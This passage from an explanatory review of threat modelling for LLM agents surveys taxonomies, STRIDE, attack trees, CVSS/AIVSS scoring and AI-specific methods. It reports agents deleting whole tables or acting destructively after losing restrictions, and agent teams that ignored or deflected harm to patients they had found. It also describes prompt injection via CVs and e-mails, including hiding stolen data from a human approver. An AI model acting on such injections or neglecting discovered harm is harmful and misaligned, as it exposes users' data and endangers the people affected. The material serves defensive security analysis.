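S is the affected *surface*, such as the agent's goal, reasoning, memory or tools. B is the *boundary* that information or authority crosses, such as that between the agent and a person, another agent, a tool or the environment. P is the violated *security property*. Besides confidentiality and availability, these properties include keeping to the authorised goal, protecting stored knowledge, acting within delegated authority and allowing human oversight. A is the *architecture* in which researchers have tested the threat, either single-agent or one of several multi-agent arrangements. A missing architecture label means only that the reviewed studies had not tried the attack in that architecture.

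The evidence covers a narrow range of architectures. Baek and colleagues closely examined 22 experimental studies, 16 of which used a single agent. They selected only studies that had released code, data or other materials, so the imbalance may be smaller in the field as a whole.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiting agent to remember a new company policy of copying all interview notes to an outside address. The agent saves the instruction. A week later, it writes up an interview with another candidate, retrieves the "policy" and e-mails the notes to the attacker. The three schemes classify these steps as follows.

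| Step | Microsoft | OWASP | Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the hidden line | Indirect prompt injection (existing, security) | ASI01, agent goal hijack | Reasoning; agent–environment boundary; goal integrity and trust |
| It saves the false policy | Memory poisoning (existing, security) | ASI06, memory and context poisoning | Memory; agent–environment boundary; integrity of stored knowledge |
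| It e-mails the notes | Agent action abuse | ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | Tools; agent–tool boundary; authorisation and confidentiality |

Microsoft lists "agent action abuse" as an effect, separately from its grid of failure modes. Bryan and colleagues use the term when an agent keeps its original purpose but also serves the attacker's, which describes this case well. Microsoft's newer category of goal hijacking fits poorly because the agent is still recruiting people. OWASP uses "goal hijack" more loosely. Sotiropoulos illustrates it with a variant of EchoLeak in which an assistant asked to summarise an e-mail thread also sends it to an outsider. Two teams could therefore both use "goal hijacking" correctly and still count the same incident differently.

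The classification by Baek and colleagues is the most useful of the three for finding controls, because developers can put a control at each boundary. They could stop text in CVs from creating memories, or use ordinary code to restrict where the agent can e-mail interview notes, which would still work if the hidden line got through the earlier steps. But Baek and colleagues state that their labels do not record order or cause. The table shows the order of events only because its rows follow the story, so a team has to write down the path of an attack separately.

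### Failures without an attacker

The agent could save a false policy without an attacker's involvement. Suppose a recruiter tells it to reject applicants for a delivery job who have no driving licence, and it later applies the rule to accountants. *MemSecBench* (2026), a test of memory poisoning, includes this kind of error among its failure types. A remembered rule may also be out of date. Checking who supplied the rule would not catch either error, because the recruiter was entitled to give it.

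An agent can also lose an instruction it still needs. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around an agent often condenses earlier parts of a long session. This step, called *context compaction*, may remove a user's order not to delete anything. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing a restriction this way. Developers can test for this by giving a restriction at the start, making the session long enough to trigger compaction, and then assigning a task that encourages the agent to break the restriction.

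Other accidents come from ambiguous or incomplete goals. In one of Bryan and colleagues' examples, a user discussing a database record tells an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. In another, an agent has to add new entries to a database that is nearly full, so it deletes all the old ones. Access controls would not prevent either mistake if the agent's normal work requires permission to delete data. Keeping backups would limit the damage whatever the cause.

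When several agents work together, one agent's mistake can lead others to make mistakes too. Sotiropoulos describes a detection agent that mistakes normal network traffic for an attack. Defensive agents accept the alert and shut down services, causing an outage. OWASP's definition of cascading failures covers both faults and attacks. Baek and colleagues include misaligned behaviour only if someone induced it, planted it or could exploit it, so their scheme is poorly suited to classifying plain mistakes.

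### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

A team can also produce a harmful result when every agent understands its own task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. Each team had a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message one another. The researchers tested five Claude models from Anthropic and ran each model about 30 times in each working arrangement.

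In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Both were impossible at once. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so even a perfect program had to treat 27. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each discharge, the average cost would be

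(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between catching cases and saving money. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, than for the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. So a developer cannot infer how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or from how the same team behaved on another task.

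Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why people in groups fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program. When they did notice that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. It is usually desirable for an agent to keep to its assigned task, but here no agent was assigned responsibility for the safety of the whole program.

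To measure this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher on safety than a team. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so the behaviours accounted for

(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 84%

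of the gap. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that controlled the behaviours directly. The researchers also told the annotating model how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements, although they required it to support them with quotations. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Tests of remedies give more direct evidence. Having agents chat as a group or review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one coder responsible for meeting it, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. On the recommender, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained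 8 points behind. A similar combination also worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

All the models came from one company, and the impossible targets may have produced larger gaps than ordinary work would. The single agent is also a debatable standard, since it caught more sepsis partly by treating more people and spending more money. The hospital should choose between those goals. If its developers give the agents both targets without saying which takes priority, the way they divide the work among agents may determine how many patients go untreated.

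## How does a diagram of a system become a ranked list of threats?

A team can find the threats to a planned product by working through a diagram of it part by part. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen's *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* divides the best-known version of this method into four steps: draw the system, match each part to the types of threat that can affect it, work out concrete threats, and write them down. Ranking the threats comes afterwards, and practitioners agree much less about how to do it.

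### Drawing a customer-mail assistant

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer its customers' e-mails. Mail-intake software receives each message and passes the text to the model. The model looks up help documents and customer records, then drafts a reply. A staff member approves or corrects the draft, and a sending service e-mails it to the customer.

A data flow diagram shows this system with four kinds of element. *External entities*, drawn as rectangles, are people or systems outside the team's control, in this case the customer and the staff member. *Processes*, drawn as circles, are running code, so the mail intake, the language model and the sending service each get a circle. *Data stores*, drawn as two parallel lines, hold the documents and the customer records. *Data flows* are arrows between the other elements, and the assistant has eight:

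| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Mail intake | The customer's e-mail |
| 2 | Mail intake | Language model | The text of the e-mail |
| 3 | Documents | Language model | Help pages |
| 4 | Customer records | Language model | Names, addresses and past orders |
| 5 | Language model | Sending service | A draft reply |
| 6 | Sending service | Staff member | The draft, for checking |
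| 7 | Staff member | Sending service | An approval or a correction |
| 8 | Sending service | Customer | The final reply |

The team adds a dotted line for the *trust boundary*, where data passes between parts with different privileges or owners. The line separates the customer from everything else, so flows 1 and 8 cross it.

*Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) gives several rules for checking such a diagram. Data has to come from somebody and go to somebody, and a process has to carry it, because data can't go straight from a person's head to a disk. The paper's example is a system that collects sales figures, and the first diagram of it contained a database that nobody read. Our diagram of the mail assistant has the opposite fault, because it shows nobody writing the documents or the customer records. In reality an employee writes them with an editing program, and could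 use it to put false or malicious text into a help page. We will assume that another team looks after the editing program and analyses it separately, but the mail team should write that decision down.

Hernan and colleagues also redrew the salespeople's computers as external entities, leaving out the company's software on them, because an attacker could use different software. For the same reason, the mail team should not assume that customers' messages come from an ordinary mail program.

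### Six types of threat and 52 pairs

Each STRIDE type violates a property that the system should have. In the method called *STRIDE per element*, the team considers only the types that usually affect each kind of element:

| Type | What happens | Property violated | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone pretends to be another person or program | Authentication | Yes | Yes | | |
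| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | Integrity | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Someone does something and can plausibly deny it | Non-repudiation | Yes | Yes | | |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains data they should not see | Confidentiality | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system | Availability | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
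| Elevation of privilege | Someone does what they have no permission to do | Authorisation | | Yes | | |
| **Types to check** | | | **2** | **6** | **3** | **3** |

With E external entities, F flows, S stores and P processes, the number of pairs to check is

2E + 3F + 3S + 6P

For the mail assistant, this gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 8 + 3 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 52 pairs. The count depends on how the team has drawn the system. Including the editing program, with one flow from the staff member and one to each store, would add 6 + 9 = 15 pairs. Shostack reports that a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements. The mail assistant's diagram has 15, so a diagram of 150 elements in the same proportions would have 520 pairs.

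According to Shostack, two Microsoft engineers based the method behind the table on an unpublished analysis of reported vulnerabilities, and it concentrates on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates. Other organisations may want to add threats that the table omits. If a data store is a log, the team should add repudiation, because someone could delete the entries that prove what happened. Shostack also suggests that "information disclosure by external entity", a box the table leaves empty, would describe some privacy problems. An example would be a customer who mentions a neighbour's illness in an e-mail.

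### Turning pairs into threats

According to Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), the list of potential threats follows automatically once the team knows the elements. The 52 pairs can be listed this way, but a pair such as "spoofing, customer" does not yet describe an event that anyone could prevent. Someone who knows the system has to work out how each threat might happen. Four of the pairs serve as examples.

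A stranger spoofs a customer by sending an e-mail with a real customer's address as the sender. The e-mail asks for a list of past orders and gives a different address for the reply. The assistant treats the sender's address as proof of identity.

*Elevation of privilege, language model.* A customer hides an instruction in an e-mail for the model to look up another person's record and include it in the reply. The model is allowed to read that record, though the customer is not. STRIDE has no separate category for this attack, known as prompt injection, so another analyst might file it under tampering. That does no harm as long as someone records the threat. Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to worry much about terminology and consider some duplication useful.

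*Repudiation, staff member.* An employee approves a reply that promises a large refund and later denies having seen it. The sending service records that someone approved the reply, but not who.

*Tampering, flow 3.* An attacker alters a help page on its way from the document store to the model. The team discards this threat because it assumes that the store and the model run on the company's own network and that only administrators can interfere with traffic between them. Scandariato and colleagues include such assumptions in the first step so that analysts can refer to them when deciding which threats apply. If the company later switches to a model that another firm hosts, the assumption fails and the team has to reconsider the threat. The assumption covers only pages in transit, so somebody could still tamper with a page in the store, which is a separate pair.

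Hernan and colleagues have the team spend most of its time on exposed flows but still look at those inside the trust boundary. Some analysts would discard every threat to the inside flows because the parts there trust one another, while others would point out that anything can fail. A flow may also be less protected than the team thinks. In the sales example from Hernan and colleagues, the team might have assumed that a program and its database shared a machine when nobody had decided this yet.

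Checklists can help find threats that nobody has thought of. The standard book on Microsoft's method contains 12 *threat trees*, which break a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, into more specific ones. One question in the trees is whether a flow is protected against someone replaying an old message. Through this question, Hernan and colleagues found an attack they had overlooked, in which a salesman submits the same figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. Asking the same question about the mail assistant might reveal that a copied approval could release a second refund.

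A team can save work by merging similar elements that use the same technology and lie within the same trust boundary. Flows 6 and 7 run between the same two elements, so the team could treat them as one two-way connection, leaving 49 pairs. Merging the two stores, along with the flows from them to the model, would remove another six pairs, but it would be a mistake even if both stores used the same database software, because a leaked customer record does harm, unlike a leaked help page.

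Finally, the team documents each threat. STRIDE has no required format for this. Scandariato and colleagues used *misuse cases*, structured descriptions of an attack that also list the points where someone could prevent or detect it. For the hidden instruction, those points would include the lookup of the record and the staff member's check of the draft.

### Attack trees

An *attack tree* shows how an attacker could combine separate threats, which a list does not. It has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. The attacker must complete every step under an AND node but only one under an OR node.

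Take the goal of obtaining another customer's record. With a hidden instruction, the attacker needs the model to obey and the staff member to approve the reply without noticing. If the team estimates these probabilities at 0.3 and 0.5, this route succeeds with probability

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The attacker could instead forge the customer's address, and the team puts the chance that this whole route succeeds at 0.1. The attacker fails only if both routes fail, so the probability of reaching the goal is

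1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.1) = 1 − 0.765 = 0.235

Both calculations assume that the events are independent, meaning the outcome of one does not change the probability of another. This assumption is often wrong. A careful attacker would tell the model to put the stolen record in an attachment with a dull name. If that raises the chance of approval to 0.9 whenever the model obeys, the hidden-instruction route succeeds with probability 0.27 and the total rises to 0.343. The two routes also depend on the same staff member. On a busy day that person may approve everything, so the routes tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one works. If the team knows nothing about how the events are related, its three original estimates allow any total from 0.1 to 0.4.

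The estimates also need a unit. If 0.15 is the chance that one e-mail succeeds, an attacker who sends ten independent e-mails has a probability of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80, of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent either, since a model that ignores one instruction may well ignore similar ones. A team should therefore use the tree mainly to see which steps an attacker cannot avoid, and treat the final figure as a rough guide.

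### Likelihood times impact

Most teams don't have probabilities, so they rate likelihood and impact on scales from 1 to 5 and multiply. With invented ratings, the three remaining threats to the mail assistant might come out like this:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction reveals another customer's record | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| A forged sender's address reveals a customer's record | 3 | 4 | 12 |
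| An employee denies having approved a refund | 2 | 2 | 4 |

This ranked list is good enough for deciding what to discuss first. But multiplying likelihood by impact can rank threats wrongly, because the ratings give only an order, not the size of the differences. Suppose one event happens once in 100 years and costs $10 million, while another happens every month and costs $1,000. The rare event costs $100,000 a year on average and the frequent one $12,000. A team could still reasonably rate the rare event 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and the frequent one 5 and 2. The scores would then be 5 and 10, which would put the less costly event first.

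Microsoft also used DREAD, which rates a threat's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Teams usually add or average the five ratings. Shostack objects that DREAD adds numbers without defining their scales, which makes a risk assessment look like a calculation when it isn't one. He says people added DREAD to Microsoft's method because threat modelling "obviously" needed a way to manage risk.

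Some of the factors are also hard to rate. If the hidden instruction gets 8, 5, 8, 3 and 9, its average is 6.6. An analyst who thinks attackers are unlikely to discover the flaw might rate discoverability 2 instead of 9, which would lower the average to 5.2, although customers would lose just as much if someone did find it. Reproducibility is hard to rate when a language model may obey an instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next.

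### A healthcare assistant

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) combines STRIDE, attack trees and ratings in a study of a healthcare assistant. The representative system has a web application, a platform with patients' records, outside services such as translators, a language model, and an *orchestrator* (an agent that plans tasks and calls the other parts). Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight trust boundaries, applied STRIDE to each element, and added threats from ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models.

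They then built attack trees for three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and disrupting access. The paper gives detailed results for the medical goal, whose tree has five main branches. In the prompt-injection branch, the attacker first needs one of five ways to get text to the model, such as using a stolen account or being a malicious user. Poisoning the model is harder because the attacker must have access to the training data, the model must still be undergoing retraining, and the data filtering must be weak.

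| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The likelihood of each risk is that of the most plausible path to it, not an average of all paths. For misdiagnosis this is prompt injection, which needs no medical knowledge or special access. If developers blocked prompt injection completely, the likelihood would come from the next most plausible path, attacks on poorly managed sessions. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate these at 3 for most attackers and 4 for an insider, so the risk of misdiagnosis might fall from 20 to 15 or stay at 20.

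The trees also show why it is a poor assumption that attacks are independent. Unchecked content from outside services allows both indirect prompt injection and poisoning of the medical knowledge base. A hospital that estimated the likelihood of each attack separately and combined the estimates as if the attacks were independent would misjudge the overall risk, and might not notice that checking this content would hinder both.

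The researchers based the scores on their own judgement and had not yet asked clinicians and security practitioners to check them. Their likelihood scale is based on the knowledge and skill an attack requires, so it measures how easy the attack is rather than how often anyone will try it. They also assumed that flows inside a trust boundary were secure, which is riskier than giving them a lower priority.

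### Scores from known vulnerabilities

Nagaraja and Bahsi's companion paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), replaces the likelihood ratings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the ten-point scale on which EchoLeak received two different scores. They prefer it to DREAD because it has standard definitions and because analysts can borrow values from similar, published vulnerabilities. In version 3.1, the ease of an attack is

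exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor has a fixed set of values. For a hidden instruction that arrives over the internet, needs no account or special conditions, and works without anyone's help, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. A serious loss of confidentiality adds 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, and CVSS rounds the total up to 7.5, which counts as high. If a staff member has to approve the reply, the value for user interaction falls from 0.85 to 0.62, and the score falls to 6.5, which counts as medium.

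To score a path, Nagaraja and Bahsi take the highest exploitability at an OR node, because the attacker will choose the easiest option, and the lowest at an AND node, because the hardest step limits the attacker. This avoids multiplying unknown probabilities. They add impact only once, at the goal, to avoid double-counting the consequences of a step, such as stealing a session, that appears in several trees. But a path with five difficult steps gets the same score as a path with one, and a second easy route to the goal doesn't raise the score. Defences that help people notice an attack, such as logs and alerts, don't lower exploitability, so a team has to consider them separately.

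Scores also depend on the scenario. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, assigns a higher CVSS score to an attack that wastes a model's tokens in one setting than in its general list, because the attacker needs no privileges in that setting. A team that copies a score from a catalogue should therefore check the conditions it was based on. Nagaraja and Bahsi also cite work by Bahar and Wazan, who found that CVSS barely distinguishes between individual attacks on language models.

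OWASP has tried to adapt CVSS to agents with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which reached version 0.8 in 2026. The analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and rates ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, tools and lasting memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The score is then

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × sum of features / 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no defences to 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the features add up to 6.5, so the final score is

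2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1

OWASP concludes that when most of the score comes from the agent's features, the team should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the technical flaw will do little to reduce the risk.

However, the formula can make threats harder to tell apart, which is a serious weakness in a ranking method. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores are spread over all four severity levels, from low to critical, but after the adjustment seven are critical and three are high. OWASP warns that scores within one level should count as equivalent, so the ranking contains less information than before. For an agent that has all ten features in full and no effective defences, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would reach 9.7 once somebody had demonstrated it. The examples all assume weak defences, and real assessments may vary more. OWASP describes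 the lower limit of 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

### Microsoft's bug bar

A bug bar avoids this arithmetic by describing situations and assigning a level to each. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote Microsoft's supplement for machine learning. They based it on the taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues but included only deliberate attacks. For severity levels, the supplement now refers readers to a separate classification for AI systems, which Microsoft (2023) announced in August 2023. The Microsoft classification contained these levels in November 2024:

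| Flaw | Circumstances | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Exposes another user's data, or acts for that user, without anyone clicking | Critical |
| Prompt injection | Does the same but needs one or more clicks | Important |
| Poisoning | The model's decisions or output affect other users | Critical |
| Poisoning | Only the attacker is affected | Low |
| Model stealing | The weights are confidential | Critical |
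| Model stealing | The weights are public | Low |
| Membership inference | The training data is confidential | Moderate |
| Extracting the system prompt | Any | Not in scope |

An analyst who uses the table needs to know what the flaw allows, but doesn't have to estimate a probability. The hidden instruction in the mail assistant would probably be rated "important", because a staff member has to approve the reply. If the company later dropped the approval step to save time, the same flaw would become "critical". One Microsoft programme pays outsiders for finding flaws in Copilot, but only flaws rated critical or important qualify.

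A fixed table can also understate a flaw that helps with a larger attack. Microsoft excludes extraction of the system prompt, yet many of its red team's most damaging attacks on agents depended on such disclosures. Microsoft's bug bar for Windows has a rule for a similar problem. If a flaw combined with the software's normal behaviour allows something worse, staff give it the higher rating. A team writing its own bug bar for an AI product could adopt the same rule.

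### Tools that generate threats

Software can produce the pairs from a drawing, and can often draft threats too. Scandariato and colleagues describe an early Microsoft prototype that generated a very long list, which users had to prune according to their assumptions. Microsoft made the tool that replaced it available for free in November 2008 (Microsoft, 2009). That tool only matched elements with STRIDE types, so users had to identify the concrete threats themselves. The newer Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool identifies threats automatically again. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Usability of Microsoft Threat Modelling Tool*, Hashim and Yusri (2025) had students draw a company's login system and then propose defences against the threats the tool listed.

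Such tools apply rules to the elements and their properties. A simplified rule might be:

if a flow crosses a trust boundary and has no encryption, list information disclosure

If the team had marked flows 1 and 8 of the mail assistant as unencrypted, this rule would flag them. A rule applies in the same way to the fiftieth flow as to the first, whereas a human reviewer may tire.

OWASP Threat Dragon, a free alternative, has rules for every kind of element except trust boundaries. OWASP's *Threat generation* explains that users can accept or ignore each suggested threat and add others by hand. According to OWASP's instructions for version 2.4, users can record why a threat does not apply, but they cannot add threats to an element they have marked as out of scope. Threat Dragon supports STRIDE and several other schemes, including LINDDUN for privacy and PLOT4ai for AI systems.

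The rules apply only to what somebody has drawn and labelled. The tool cannot detect that the mail team left out the editing program, or check whether the assumption about the internal network is true. It also has little information about how a threat would work. Shostack points out that tampering with a web request is very different from tampering with a call between two programs on one computer, though both are "tampering with a data flow".

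The simplified rule also misses prompt injection. It covers only flows that cross the trust boundary, so it checks flow 1, where the customer's e-mail arrives, but not flow 2, which carries the same text to the model inside the boundary. Encrypting flow 1 would satisfy the rule, but the hidden instruction would be just as dangerous because the attacker wrote the e-mail. A general STRIDE rule treats the language model like any other process, such as the sending service, so someone has to add a rule for processes that may treat data as instructions. Such additions are part of adapting these diagrams to machine learning.

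Hashim and Yusri mention that data flow diagrams don't capture timing or sequence either. The numbers on the mail assistant's flows are only labels, so the diagram doesn't show that a reply can leave on flow 8 only after an approval on flow 7. If a programming error let replies go out after ten minutes without an answer from the staff member, the diagram would look the same. In 2008, Shostack listed comparing models with finished code as an open research problem. Until a team makes that comparison, its ranked list applies to the system it meant to build, which may differ from the one it built.

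## How have these diagrams been adapted to machine learning?

The mail assistant's diagram leaves out the language model's training data, its weights, and the system prompt. It also does not mark flow 2, the customer's e-mail, as text that the model may treat as instructions. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* attributes such gaps to the kind of software that threat modelling was developed for, which had known code paths, predictable inputs and outputs, and fairly stable failure modes. Since 2019, researchers and companies have tried to close the gaps by changing the questions a team asks, what it draws, or the threats it checks for.

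### Microsoft's questions of 2019

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), who also wrote Microsoft's bug bar for machine learning, kept the ordinary diagram in their guide *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* but changed the advice on trust boundaries. Developers tend to trust their training data, but Marshall and colleagues tell them to assume that an attacker has already corrupted it and compromised the organisation that supplied it. The training data and the machines that hold it therefore belong in the threat model. In one of their examples, a company trains a model on oil prices from a well-known website. An attacker who breaks into the website can poison the data at will, and nothing looks wrong on the company's side.

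The guide has three groups of questions for a design review:

- **Training data.** If somebody poisoned the data, how would you know? Who can contribute to it? Could you trace a bad record to the moment it entered, and go back to an earlier model?
- **Harm to customers.** What would it take to make the model shut out legitimate users? Could somebody work out that a particular person was in the training data?
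- **Suppliers and partners.** Who can query the model, and how quickly could you revoke their access? Could a partner build a harmful product on top of it?

Security engineers and data scientists rarely have each other's skills, but the questions let them discuss a design without either group having to retrain. Some questions are also useful because a team can't answer them. For example, the mail team has no good answer when asked whether the developers have defined a well-formed input for the model, since a customer may write anything.

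The second half of the guide describes 11 threats from the taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues, with defences and a "traditional parallel" for each. For example, altering an input to get a chosen answer resembles remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker now controls the model's behaviour. Ruining a whole training set is like denial of service. Other parallels are strained. For model stealing, Marshall and colleagues suggest both tampering and information disclosure, followed by a question mark. They call membership inference a privacy issue rather than a security issue and leave the response to privacy staff.

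Prompt injection is not among the 11 threats. The nearest is reprogramming, which also works through a specially crafted query. Microsoft still refers teams building generative AI applications for sensitive data to the 2019 guide, but now also tells them to treat all external input as untrusted and isolate it from system instructions. Without that advice, the mail team could work through the whole list and miss the hidden instruction in a customer's e-mail.

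### STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, start from assets, meaning the things that a machine-learning project produces or uses. They follow the project from its requirements through data management, training, tuning and deployment to maintenance, and list the assets at each stage. Their method, STRIDE-AI, then has four steps:

1. State what each asset is for.
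2. Note which other assets it depends on.
3. Describe the defects that could stop it from doing its job, with their causes or effects.
4. Match each of these failure modes to the security property it violates, and so to a STRIDE threat.

The first three steps are a failure mode and effects analysis, the engineering method that Bryan and colleagues also used for agents. This analysis makes the team consider assets that an ordinary diagram rarely shows. Developers use validation data, for instance, to decide when to stop training, usually when the model's errors on it start to rise. Changing even a single item in that data may produce a false rise and end the training too early.

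For the fourth step, Mauri and Damiani redefine the six properties behind STRIDE:

| Property | Meaning for a machine-learning system | STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The model verifiably produced the output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised parties cannot change or add to information at any stage | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced the output | Repudiation |
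| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals nothing beyond its input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can send inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

The biggest change is to the definition of availability. A service is ordinarily available if it responds, but a machine learning model that responds promptly with nonsense counts as unavailable.

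Mauri and Damiani also define confidentiality for training data more exactly. Suppose a model F is trained on a data set, and a second model F′ is trained on the same set with one entry e replaced by a random one. The training set is confidential if, for every e, an observer learns the same about e from F as from F′. This definition is related to differential privacy but stricter, since differential privacy allows a limited difference. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails the test completely. It labels each new item by finding the most similar training example, so anyone who receives the model also receives the data.

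Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts hardware failures at solar farms. Devices at the power stations sign the sensor readings before sending them, so the analyst could rule out an attacker who inserts false readings. But the energy company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the signatures do not protect them. An attacker there could label readings from failing equipment as normal. The analyst found this gap by following the data from one stage to the next. The trial covered one system, and Mauri and Damiani ran it themselves, so it does not show whether another analyst would have found the same gap.

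### A threat to the mail assistant's documents

STRIDE-AI was written before most companies were connecting language models to their documents, and its tables have no entry for pages that a model reads while in use. The closest entries are "raw data" and "pre-processed data". The mail team should use both, because the raw-data entry omits tampering, even though the attacks listed beside it include a stealthy change to raw data.

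The purpose of the document store is to give the model correct and sufficiently complete information about the company's products. Suppose the employee who writes the help pages relies on material from the manufacturers. The third and fourth steps might then produce these results:

| Failure mode | Property violated | Threat | Would ordinary STRIDE list it for a data store? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the refund instructions | Integrity | Tampering | Yes |
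| A reply quotes a page meant only for staff | Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Yes |
| A page presented as the manufacturer's comes from somebody else | Authenticity | Spoofing | No |
| Pages that customers need are missing | Availability | Denial of service | Only if someone deletes them or blocks access |

The missing pages are the most interesting addition. Mauri and Damiani report cases in which companies deliberately released biased data, hoping that competitors would train on it and make worse products. A manufacturer could do something similar to the mail assistant by leaving out of the material it supplies the page that says a fault in one of its washing machines entitles owners to a free repair. When owners wrote in, the model would find only a page about choosing a replacement and draft its reply from that. Every page in the store is genuine and unaltered, and the store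 responds normally, so an analyst using the ordinary table would probably find nothing wrong.

"Denial of service" is an odd name for this problem, but the name matters less than the question that led to it. To remedy the problem, the team can compare the subjects customers write about with those the pages cover, and ask the manufacturer about the gaps.

### Working from known attacks

STRIDE-AI's asset lists are most useful to people who build models. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024) argue in *ADMIn* that the lists may be a poor fit for organisations that buy AI software, and that starting from published attacks applies existing research more directly. Their diagram shows how developers make an AI product rather than how data moves through the finished one. It has ten processes, from gathering requirements to monitoring the deployed model. The team removes those that do not apply, then checks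 the rest against a list of attacks on data, on the model and on inputs.

The mail team doesn't train any models, so it would remove most of the diagram and concentrate on attacks on inputs, which include prompt injection, denial of service, evasion and message interception. This saves time, but removing the training processes also removes the reminder that someone else trained the model and an attacker could have poisoned it. An attack list drawn from research may also include attacks that assume impractical numbers of queries, as *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* found, so a team has to check what each attack requires before ranking it.

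*Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), by researchers at the telecoms company Ericsson, analyses AI that operators of future 6G mobile networks could offer to customers. Its framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and possible defences for each group.

### ThreatFinderAI

Matching assets to attacks by hand is slow. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates much of this work. It adds 72 symbols for AI assets to a common diagram editor, each with a machine-readable label that gives details such as its category.

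The user first names the asset and security property that matter most, then draws a diagram of the system. Von der Assen and colleagues advise including the collection of training data in the diagram, even when another company did it, because an attack could start there. The tool extracts the assets from the diagram and looks them up in three catalogues: ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a list from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The user decides which of the suggested threats apply, chooses from suggested defences and, if necessary, estimates the cost of the remaining risk.

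To test ThreatFinderAI, four experts first analysed a planned platform for clinical data without the tool and found 44 threats. Seven people with no stated knowledge of cybersecurity then analysed the same platform using the tool. According to the experts, four of the seven found every relevant threat. These four were two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist.

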